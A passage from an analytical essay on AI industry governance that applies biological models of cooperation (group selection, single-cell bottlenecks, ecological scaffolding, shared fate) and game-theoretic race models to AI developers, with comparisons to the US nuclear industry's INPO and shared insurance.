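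The third problem seems the most serious, because it would remain even if there were a hundred national industries. How serious it is depends on the kind of restraint. A country may keep most of the benefit at home when its companies leak less customer data, but it shares the benefit with the world when they refuse to build a dangerous model.

### Rules that governments copy

A defender of the biological comparison can reply that groups of people don't need offspring for selection to act on them. Theorists of cultural group selection argue that customs and institutions spread because the groups that have them do better. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* reduces the requirements to differences between groups and unequal spread, which can happen through imitation or the failure of groups that lack the trait. Lobster crews can see a neighbour's radio antenna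 and copy it. They can't see a good bookkeeping system, but it may still spread if crews without one tend to go out of business. Any government can read another's AI law and copy it, but the skill of the inspectors who enforce it is harder to see, more like the bookkeeping.

According to the theory, punishment can also offset the within-group term. If it cancels what people gain by breaking a community's rule, competition inside the community stops eroding the rule. In the example above, a fine of 0.1 on unrestrained companies would bring the within-group term to zero. Even the small difference between industries in the second row would then favour restraint, provided the benefit stayed at home. This seems right, but a government would have to set up the policing first, and selection between countries could only help it spread.

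It could also be very slow. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated the speed in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), using anthropologists' records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. If only groups without a useful custom died out, at the median rate, and the survivors refilled the empty places in proportion to their numbers, the custom would need about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from a tenth of groups to nine-tenths. Soltis and his colleagues put the minimum at 500 to 1,000 years.

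Even this may be too fast. Turchin points out that the losers of a clan war mostly scattered and joined relatives in other clans, which meant that many clans disappeared but few cultures did. The staff of a failed AI company do much the same when a rival hires them.

Practices can spread by imitation without anybody failing. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and that December South Korea's parliament passed a law that similarly puts heavier duties on higher-risk uses. The main duties of the European law had not yet begun to apply, so nobody could have known whether it worked. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares this sort of spread to contagion, in which a trait can travel regardless of its effect on the host's welfare. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* distinguishes one group outcompeting another,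 which is natural selection on groups, from people choosing to copy a successful group, which is not selection in terms of biological fitness.

Governments can learn from one another within months. Whether they learn the right lesson depends on their judgement and on the evidence other countries publish, and the history of cells and colonies adds little to either.

### How a single-cell bottleneck works

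Animals and plants get their variation between groups from the single-cell bottleneck, the stage at which a new body starts from one cell. If a group instead starts from *k* unrelated cells that contribute equally, two cells picked at random from it share a founder with probability 1/*k*. This probability is the group's relatedness, *r*, which is 1 with one founder and 0.1 with ten.

Suppose one in ten cells in a large pool is a cheat. If each new group starts from one cell, a tenth of the groups consist entirely of cheats and the rest contain none, so the cheats can exploit only each other. If each group starts from ten cells, about 65% of groups contain at least one cheat and practically none consist only of cheats, so almost every cheat has non-cheats to exploit.

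1/*k* is also the share of variation between groups, so the rule from the ten companies applies here too. If the benefit is three times the cost, restraint spreads when groups have one or two founders, breaks even with three and declines with more. With ten founders, it spreads only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost. New groups also form every generation, which sorts the cells again and keeps the gain from shrinking as it does among the companies.

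A new mutant can cheat while a body is alive. But once it has passed through an egg, it lives in a body made entirely of its own kind, with no cooperative neighbours to exploit (Jahan, Scott and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the coordination hypothesis*). Its cheating therefore lasts one lifetime at most.

A bottleneck may do more than suppress conflict. Lewis Wolpert and Szathmáry proposed that cells need the same genes to coordinate at all, because a body can develop reliably only if its cells follow the same rules. Jahan and colleagues tested the idea in a social amoeba, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather when they starve, crawl towards light as a slug, and then form spores. They mixed strains that had evolved apart without ever going through the social stage, so the strains had no history of conflict. The mixed slugs moved as well as unmixed ones and made more spores than expected,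 but fewer of their cells both migrated and became spores, so the results support the hypothesis partially at most. Companies probably have less need to be alike in order to coordinate, since competitors with nothing else in common can adopt the same testing standard.

Uniformity can also be a disadvantage. Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019), in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, modelled groups of up to seven cells of two types and compared 37 ways in which a group might grow and split. Only eight were best under any conditions. Splitting into single cells could be best where mixed groups did badly, as with free riders. But where mixed groups did better than uniform ones, the best life cycle was to grow as large as possible and split into two nearly equal halves. Some cyanobacteria reproduce by breaking their filaments into shorter chains, so each new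 colony probably starts with both the cells that photosynthesise and the few that capture nitrogen. An AI industry could also benefit from staying mixed, if companies that use different methods are better at finding the flaws in one another's models.

### Narrow and wide bottlenecks in a bacterium

Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, tested whether a narrower bottleneck favours every kind of cooperation in the same organism. They used the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, which cooperates in several ways. Its cells hunt other bacteria together and release enzymes that digest food for their neighbours. When they starve, they build fruiting bodies full of spores, and the spores help one another to germinate.

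The researchers took the bacteria through ten rounds of a life cycle. In each round the cells grew in a rich liquid and then starved on agar, where they formed spores. Heat then killed any cells that hadn't formed spores. The spores spent four days on a lawn of *E. coli*, where they had to germinate and hunt. At the end of each round the researchers moved either 1% or 15% of the population into fresh liquid to start the next. They ran four lines at each transfer size and examined clones from one representative line of each in detail.

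| Cooperative trait, compared with the ancestor | After 1% bottlenecks | After 15% bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Improved | About the same |
| Spore production | About the same | Reduced |
| Predation | Reduced | Improved in two of three clones |
| Germination | Reduced | Improved |

The narrow bottleneck thus favoured growth and spore production, and the wide one favoured predation and germination. Some of this was a trade-off, since among 13 wild strains the better spore producers tended to germinate less well. The wide bottleneck also allowed more exploitation. In one pairing from that regime, a clone that made few spores alone made many more alongside a productive clone, whose output fell. Yet clones from the wide regime outcompeted their ancestors over two rounds of the whole life cycle, while clones from the narrow regime only matched theirs.

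These results don't show what a single-cell bottleneck would do. Even the 1% transfer carried about 100,000 cells, so 1/*k* would be close to zero under both regimes if the founders were unrelated. Kalathera and colleagues also built a simulation in which the outcome depended on the cost of cooperating and how widely the benefits of germination spread, but not on the size of the bottleneck. They concluded that bottleneck size alone can't explain what they saw. The experiment does count against the assumption that letting fewer members through a bottleneck makes the survivors more cooperative in every respect. That is a weak reason to doubt that licensing fewer AI developers would by itself improve their safety testing, their honesty with regulators and their willingness to share research all at once.

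### Founders, model copies and chips

A company may go through something like a bottleneck when it starts with a few founders who think alike. That could help to explain why its staff cooperate, but it doesn't affect how the company treats its competitors. Even if every frontier developer descended from one start-up, their common origin wouldn't give them the reason for restraint that it gives cells. A cell that restrains itself helps relatives that carry the same genes, so its own genes spread. A company gains nothing when a competitor succeeds with the same methods, and often loses.

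AI models resemble clonal cells much more closely than AI developers do. Training produces one set of weights, and a developer can run many copies of it at once. The copies are at least as alike as the cells that grow from one egg. They also do different work depending on the signals they receive. One copy may draft a contract while another corrects software, much as nerve and liver cells use the same genes differently.

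But these copies are products of rival companies. OpenAI's copies are one set of clones and Anthropic's are another, and uniformity within each set does not reduce the rivalry between the companies. The copies also lack the biological reason for cooperation. A liver cell's restraint helps pass on its genes through the body's eggs or sperm, but a copy of a model can't pass on its weights in this way, because the developer decides which weights to keep and train further. Copies of one model may still cooperate well, but if so, it is because of how the developer trained and instructed them.

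The similarity between copies does matter to an inspector, because testing one copy gives evidence about how all of them will behave under similar conditions. Testing one bank employee doesn't give that kind of evidence about the others. The similarity also means that a flaw in one copy is present in all of them.

Advanced chips are the part of the industry that people most often call a bottleneck. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of such chips and the equipment for making them. This is a bottleneck in supply, not descent. Buying from the same supplier doesn't make companies more alike, so it doesn't raise relatedness. It doesn't bring their interests closer either, because if chips are scarce, developers have one more thing to compete for.

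The narrow supply of chips does give a regulator leverage. For example, a government could make access to chips conditional on inspections and cut off any developer that refused. This would be policing by an outside body, and it would work only as far as that body was willing and able to enforce the rule.

### Whether imposed structure can do a bottleneck's work

Some biologists argue that the environment can supply the missing structure, an idea Black, Bourrat and Rainey named ecological scaffolding. The first multicellular groups couldn't reproduce as groups, so explaining that ability by selection among reproducing groups would be circular. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how the environment could impose something like reproduction on groups.

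In their model, food lies in separate patches and one cell colonises each patch. Its descendants multiply, use up the food and begin to die. At fixed intervals, something like wind or a tide carries surviving cells to fresh patches, one cell to each. Patches with more survivors seed more new patches. Mutations make some cells grow faster, and within any patch the faster cells outcompete the others.

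Whether faster or slower growth evolves depends on when dispersal comes. At the starting growth rate, a patch's population peaks after 16.5 units of time. When dispersal came at 10 units, while the cells were still multiplying, faster growth evolved. When it came at 30 units, fast-growing populations had already exhausted their food and died back, so patches of slower cells had more survivors to send out. Over 200 rounds the cells evolved to grow more slowly, and the patches did better as a result. Black and colleagues compare this to a virulent germ that dies out because it kills its host before it can spread.

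Black and colleagues then let some cells turn into a type that could neither divide nor travel but helped others to disperse. When dispersal came late, this type persisted, and the chance of producing one at each division settled at about 8%. They don't assume cooperation at the outset, and no cell in the model polices another. They also cite an experiment in which *Pseudomonas* bacteria had to alternate between forming a mat and dispersing from it. After ten generations of mats, the lineages had become significantly fitter, and the most successful had evolved a genetic switch between the two phases.

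A government could in principle act as a scaffold for AI developers, since *Individuality Through Ecology* allows a living partner to serve as one. But the model needs many patches that empty and refill, each from a single founder, with no movement between them. As with the red and green bacteria, a regulator has too few industries to close down and replace, and developers also hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. Black and colleagues say that the effects survive somewhat wider bottlenecks and irregular dispersal only up to a point, and that suitable conditions are probably rare even in nature. A developer could run such a regime on its own AI systems, since it can keep many populations of them apart and delete most, but this would breed AI models without changing the rivalry between companies.

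The point about timing applies better to AI developers. Investors and customers often reward a developer soon after it releases a model, while any harm may take years to appear. In the model's terms, this is early dispersal, which favors speed. A government could delay some of the reward, for example by awarding public contracts based on a company's safety record over several years. This could work without companies dying out, because their managers could anticipate the reward. But it would then be an ordinary incentive, which economists would recommend even without the bacterial model.

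The scaffold also has to stay in place, because the group-level properties would disappear at once if someone removed the patches from the model, as Black and colleagues acknowledge. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, worked out when a trait that evolved on a scaffold would outlast it. Cells in their model either divide or leave for another patch. If each cell has a fixed tendency to do one or the other, the old behaviour evolves again when the old conditions return. If cells can sense how crowded the patch is and respond to it, the new behaviour can persist.

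Doulcier and colleagues derived three conditions for a new behaviour to last after the scaffold is removed. The old behaviour must be unstable with the scaffold in place, and both the old and new behaviours must be stable without it. The scaffold must also stay up until the population has moved far enough towards the new behaviour to go the rest of the way without it.

A temporary rule on AI developers might meet these conditions if it changed what others expect of them. Suppose a law required outside audits for ten years, and meanwhile customers and insurers came to insist on them. Audits might then continue after the law lapsed, because a company that dropped them would lose business. A temporary halt to training would probably fail the first condition. Restraint wouldn't be stable once the halt ended, because any company that still held back would fall behind those that resumed training.

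## Do AI developers share a common fate?

An AI company that holds back falls behind and loses out, because the winner keeps the gains. Cells in a body don't have this problem because they share a common fate, meaning that each gains or loses with the group and can't profit from its failure. They all gain when the body reproduces and lose when it dies, and apart from a few transmissible cancers, they can't live outside it for long.

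AI developers may share some losses, because one company's disaster could ruin the others, but each keeps its own gains. Google and Meta would also probably survive a collapse of the AI business, since they earn most of their money from advertising, though Anthropic might not. In Frank's model, members share the group's output, and developers who share only losses meet at most half of that condition.

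### A race between two developers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the other half matters. Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1, and each can be careful or race. The risk of a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone is 5% if both are careful, and each developer that races adds five percentage points. If there is no disaster, developers that made the same choice are equally likely to win, while one that raced against a careful rival has a 70% chance. The expected return from racing against a careful rival is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

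| | Risk of disaster | A's return if the winner keeps the prize | B's return if the winner keeps the prize | Each one's return if they split the prize equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| A races, B is careful | 10% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Both race | 15% | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

When the winner keeps the prize, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing raises A's return from 0.475 to 0.63 if B is careful, and from 0.27 to 0.425 if B races. Both therefore race, even though the disaster hurts them equally, and both end up with less than if both had been careful.

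If AI developers split the prize equally no matter who wins, racing only adds risk, so being careful is always the better choice. The split doesn't have to be exactly equal, but racing is still the better choice unless the loser receives at least 43% of the prize.

A large enough loss could also make care a better choice than racing. Suppose each developer loses a further amount D in a disaster, on top of the prize. Racing adds 0.05 × D to a developer's expected losses and 0.155 × the prize to its expected winnings, so care is better once D is more than 3.1 times the prize. A company can hardly lose that much, because it can't lose more than it owns. The people who run it can, if the disaster might kill them or their families, but then their restraint depends on how likely they think that is.

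### When careful conduct wins in published models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats the extent to which developers share gains as a variable. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called "enmity". A rival's success is as good as a team's own when e = 0 and as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

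If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is how much skill matters, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Complete safety is therefore the equilibrium when µ is at least e × n. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity brings two teams to complete safety but leaves five with a 60% risk.

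Information about capabilities undoes some of this. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 56% risk if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if every team knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has an extra reason to cut corners. The exact percentages mean little, since the model assumes disaster is certain for a team that takes no precautions, but it seems plausible that teams with this information would take more risk than teams without it. Sharing half the gains could therefore be enough only if teams can't tell who is ahead.

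*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that learn by imitating those that do well. Two developers race over a number of rounds, collecting a small benefit in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe conduct has a cost and moves a developer at speed 1. Unsafe conduct has no cost and moves it at a higher speed, s, but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. An inspector may also catch an unsafe developer in any round, in which case it loses that round's benefit.

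When the race is short and the final prize dominates, developers do better on average if all of them are safe, provided p > 1 − 1/s. But imitation leads to safe conduct only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between the two, imitation leads developers to unsafe conduct that leaves them worse off. With five developers the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one that cuts corners and wins.

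When the risk is below 33%, Han and colleagues advise against regulation because unsafe development gives the highest "social welfare". But they measure welfare by developers' average earnings, which excludes harm to the public. A government that cares about the public would want safe development even at risks much lower than 33%.

They also tested what happens when a setback hits the unsafe developer's careful rival too. In a short race this made no difference to the thresholds, because a careful rival that has lost the race has little left to lose. In a long race it made unsafe conduct more common, because imitators compare how well developers are doing, and a loss that falls on everybody doesn't change the ranking. Take a market worth 4 a round, a cost of care of 1 and no inspections, and suppose some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. By the formulas, these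 conditionally safe developers win out over unsafe ones if the risk exceeds 25%, as long as setbacks hit only unsafe developers. If setbacks hit both equally, the risk has to exceed 50%.

Tan (2025) reaches a starker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* for two rivals, which he mostly takes to be the United States and China. The first to deploy a transformative AI pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins an asset worth V. If it isn't safe, both sides lose D. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With I = 1, a 90% chance of safety and D = 10, a rival deploys once V passes 1.11, although deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 2.22, and for the two sides together only above 3.33. Raising D increases the last two thresholds but not the first.

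In the two-developer example, by contrast, a large D did lead to restraint, because a developer that slows down lowers the total risk by five points even if its rival keeps racing. In Tan's model, restraint doesn't improve safety because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Which case is closer to the truth for AI probably depends on how many rivals are close behind. A developer with a long lead can make the world safer by slowing down, but one of five evenly matched developers can do little.

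*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint (pacing) from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing can last, and at high risk racing can't. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing.

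The risk of disaster must be high before pacing is as profitable as racing. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, safety advances at half of top speed, and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing then lowers growth by 10 percentage points a year, so by Fudenberg and Koh's formula it becomes as profitable as racing only when the risk reaches about 10% a year. The firms in their model count a disaster only as the end of their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves sooner if they cared about the wider damage. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities, whereas ignorance is an advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each team in that model chooses its safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond.

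*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory race in which pairs of players chose between safe steps of 1 and unsafe steps of 1.5, with a prize of 100 for whoever went further. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out that player's earnings. A player who was behind could therefore take unsafe steps and risk nothing unless those steps brought them level or ahead by the end. A struggling AI company may be in much the same position, since it has little to lose from an accident and a great deal to gain from catching up.

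### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry may be the closest that competing companies have come to sharing a common fate. In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made operators of similar reactors shut them down for changes and issued no new operating licences for about a year.

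The nuclear companies responded within months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, in addition to the government's inspections (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Every couple of years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced operators on loan from other companies to grade each plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but tells the industry's chief executives, who can see whose plant is letting the others down. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

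Insurance ties the operators together more formally. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every other operator must contribute, up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. This possible burden is large enough that the NRC has examined it in a report to Congress. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise they were one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The operators also own a mutual company, NEIL, that insures their plants against damage, so a careless member costs the others money directly. NEIL aims to hold enough money for two losses at the policy limit (NEIL, 2025).

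INPO also relied on the regulator's power to close a plant. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO's inspectors had complained about the operators' conduct for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management too strongly for the directors to ignore, and the company's president resigned. INPO and the NRC still work together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

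According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the country hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO was founded. That is a fair measure of success, though luck played some part. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

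AI developers have parts of this arrangement. Lawfare reports that every major developer except xAI belongs to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but that the forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Peer review has barely begun. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but didn't inspect each other's sites or give grades. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons for such bodies from aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that voluntary schemes can be useful because developers have the expertise.

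AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared insurance or its regulator. No American law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Developers can choose whether to submit their models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* complains that the centre has a budget of only $15 million and that companies "can walk away at any time". Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers are unlikely to fill the gap themselves because preparing for failures benefits the whole industry, while the cost falls on whoever prepares. Nuclear operators had the same problem, and their insurance helped to solve it by making each of them pay for the others' failures.

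AI developers also sell to the same customers everywhere, and this difference from nuclear power seems harder to fix. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly and sold power at prices set by state commissions. An operator in Georgia lost no customers when one in Illinois ran its reactors better, so although their gains were separate, the two could lend each other staff and tell each other about their mistakes. This cooperation is under strain even in nuclear power, where Camacho reports that several start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. A start-up with no running reactors has less to lose from another company's accident than a utility with ten.

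### How closely AI developers are tied together now

AI developers do share some consequences, because trouble at one or two companies sometimes leads regulators to investigate others. In August 2025 a family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son, and Reuters published Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say to children. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies, including Alphabet, Snap and xAI. But answering a regulator's questions is a far smaller burden than closing a reactor, and governments can also single a company out. Third Way reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive aimed at one model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

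Investors also treat AI companies as a group. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October 2026 and 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After a briefing on its finances and a sharp fall in the market, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. Developers do share a fate here, but mainly because they are all exposed to doubts about debt and future profits, and a company can't protect itself from a falling market by testing its models more carefully.

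Cross-investment looks like a stronger tie. After Anthropic's IPO, Google owned 13.7% of the company and Amazon 14.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Google also competes with Anthropic to build frontier models and sells it computing power. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the IPO. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

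The two-developer race gives a rough idea of what such a stake can do. Suppose A owns a fraction h of B, and B owns none of A. If A races while B is careful, A's own payoff rises by 0.155 and B's falls by 0.205, so A prefers care only if h is more than 0.155/0.205, or about 76%. At 13.7%, A's total payoff, including its share of B's, is 0.667 if it races against a careful rival and 0.54 if both are careful. B's incentives don't change. Google also can't use its stake to slow Anthropic down, because the shares have no votes. The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

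An investor with equal stakes in both developers would get the same share of the prize whoever wins, so it would lose whenever either of them races. Index funds come closest to this. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports an estimate that they will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. But index funds rarely tell companies how fast to develop products. Even for airlines, where economists have studied common ownership most, they still dispute whether it softens competition. Chip makers also have investments across the industry, but they sell more chips during a race, and Nvidia could gain more from the extra sales than it loses from a somewhat higher risk to its investments.

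Cross-investment may even speed up the race. Anthropic has about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and some of its largest suppliers are also its investors. About $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of September 2026, more than twice its revenue in the first nine months of that year, so the company needs its next model to sell.

Anthropic's stock market listing gave it many shareholders who profit when it beats OpenAI. At the offer price, the seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI, which may list in 2027, had hurried to secure its own investors before Anthropic's listing and had cut the prices of its cheaper models, The Paypers reports. Two companies that shared a fate would have little reason to compete in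 these ways. In late November, OpenAI's leaders argued that the industry needs common safety rules because a cautious company will otherwise lose to careless competitors, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

On balance, AI developers appear to share market swings, some regulatory attention and perhaps the worst disasters, but these ties appear far too weak to make one developer's gain a gain for another.

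### Proposals to create a common fate

OpenAI's 2018 Charter was an early attempt to give AI developers a common fate. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

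The idea makes sense in the two-developer race. Suppose both are racing, but A is far enough ahead to win four times in five. A's expected prize is then 0.68 and B's is 0.17. If B stops racing and helps A, and A can then be careful, the risk falls from 15% to 5% and the combined expected prize rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Both are better off if B receives between 18% and 28% of the prize. However, the Charter leaves such terms to case-by-case agreements, and without a share B would give up its 0.17 and get nothing in return.

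A harder problem is that OpenAI decides for itself whether another project is safety-conscious, and developers tend to think themselves the safest. In Tan's model, if a developer believes that its own system would be safe with 95% probability and its rival's with 90%, and that a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning the prize would be good, the perceived difference in safety makes being first worth an extra half a prize to it. The more such a developer fears disaster, the harder it races. A promise to step aside is therefore least likely to take effect when the developer that made it worries most about disaster. Competition law may also get in the way, since authorities usually object when one large company agrees with another to leave a market.

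*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews models in which developers may promise each other to act safely and face sanctions if they break the promise. In these models, such agreements reduce unsafe conduct where it does harm, without the over-regulation that blanket penalties cause. The Charter's promise carries no such sanction.

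Windfall commitments would share the prize itself. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to donate a share of any extreme profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs little while such profits look unlikely. Tan treats the idea as a way to guarantee the loser part of the prize, and calculates the share needed to delay deployment until it benefits both sides. With the earlier figures (I = 1, a 90% chance of safety and D = 10), that share is a third, and it approaches a half as D grows.

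But O'Keefe and colleagues have the winner give to humanity in general, so the losing developer gets nothing and losing is no easier to accept. If the winner donates half the prize, every return in the two-developer table halves, and racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. A donation helps only if developers also face a loss that it doesn't reduce, such as harm from a disaster. If the winner gives away 80% of the prize, care becomes the better choice once each developer would lose more than 0.62 times the original prize in a disaster, instead of 3.1 times.

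Even this assumes that the people in charge don't value the money they give away. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A founder who cares as much about a donation as about personal wealth has the same reason to win as before the pledge, and one with ambitious charitable plans may have a stronger one.

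OpenAI's history suggests that companies can drop commitments to share profits when the sums become large. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no limit on gains, and left the non-profit with about 26% of the company. That stake was worth more than $100 billion, so the public may still benefit a great deal.

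Benefit sharing between countries might do more, because governments often support their developers out of fear of being left with nothing. A binding promise of access to the winner's AI systems, or of part of the revenue, would lower what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. The promise would need to be generous, because in Tan's model a government that expects a rival to win everything, including military dominance, would be unlikely to accept a few per cent of the revenue. It would also need to be credible after one side had won, when the winner would have the least reason to keep it.

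Another approach is to share the losses, as nuclear operators do. Suppose each accident creates a liability of F. In the two-developer race, if the company that causes the accident pays all of it, racing adds 0.05 × F to that company's costs, and F must exceed 3.1 times the prize for being careful to be the better choice. If the two companies split it equally, the threshold doubles to 6.2 times the prize. Pooling therefore weakens each company's motive to be careful, in line with Han and colleagues' finding about long races. But it also gives each company a reason to inspect the other, since it will pay for half of the other's accidents.

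Tan prefers to charge the developer alone. The developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not an accident followed. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the cost of the disaster. He concedes that nobody could pay that, although smaller deposits would still help. The nuclear scheme involves modest sums and works because its members inspect one another and the NRC can close a plant. If developers had to pool their liability without inspections or a regulator, they would probably take more risks than if each paid for its own accidents.

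## What happens when a developer can leave the jurisdiction?

AI developers can move much of what they own abroad, unlike American nuclear operators, who can't move their reactors to avoid paying for one another's accidents. Exit means moving a company, its computing, staff or sales out of a rule's reach. A developer that managed this could avoid both the inspections and the shared losses. Frank's model excludes exit by assuming that members stay in their groups, as most do in nature.

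### Exit in biology

Biologists estimate that a nerve-sheath cell in one Tasmanian devil turned cancerous in about 1986. Devils bite each other's faces when they fight or mate, and the bites carry living tumour cells into the wounds. The first devil died long ago, but its cancer has spread across most of Tasmania, and the number of devils has fallen by about 80%.

The cancer can therefore outlive its host if the host bites another devil before dying. A devil's immune system would normally attack cells from another animal, as it would a badly matched skin graft. The cancer also escapes this policing, because its cells display few of the surface proteins that would mark them as foreign.

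Cancer cells rarely escape from one animal to another, probably because they need both a way to travel and a way past the next animal's defences. A transmissible cancer in dogs, which spreads during mating, is less deadly than the one in Tasmanian devils. It is thousands of years old and often shrinks once the immune system responds to it.

Many microbes that live inside other organisms can change hosts, but the bacterium *Buchnera*, which makes nutrients for aphids, passes only from mother to offspring. It can no longer live outside an aphid, so it does well only if the aphid does. In 2006, Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox tested the effect of changing hosts on algae that live inside a jellyfish. They let some algae pass only from parent to offspring and moved others between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that changed hosts evolved to multiply and spread faster, and their jellyfish grew and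 reproduced less.

But the ability to leave doesn't always end cooperation. The bacteria that capture nitrogen for soybeans live in the soil, enter the plant's roots and later return to the soil. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues kept some of these bacteria in air without nitrogen, so they had none to give the plant. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as those that supplied nitrogen, apparently because the plant cut off their oxygen. A soybean can't keep its bacteria from leaving, but it can make their success inside the root depend on what they supply. Governments can similarly make a foreign company's success in their market depend on what it contributes.

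A small change to Frank's model gives an idea of how much exit a group can stand. Suppose each member can carry off a fraction e of what it takes, and keeps that part even if the group's output collapses. Without policing, its fitness becomes

*w = (z/Z) × [1 − (1 − e)·Z]*

Competitiveness then settles at (1 − r)/(1 − e) instead of 1 − r, where e is the share that companies can take with them when they leave. For five unrelated companies, r = 0.2. If they can take nothing with them, competitiveness is 0.8 and the group keeps a fifth of its potential output. If they can take a tenth, competitiveness rises to 0.89 and the group keeps a ninth. If they can take a fifth, competitiveness reaches 1 and the group keeps none of its potential output.

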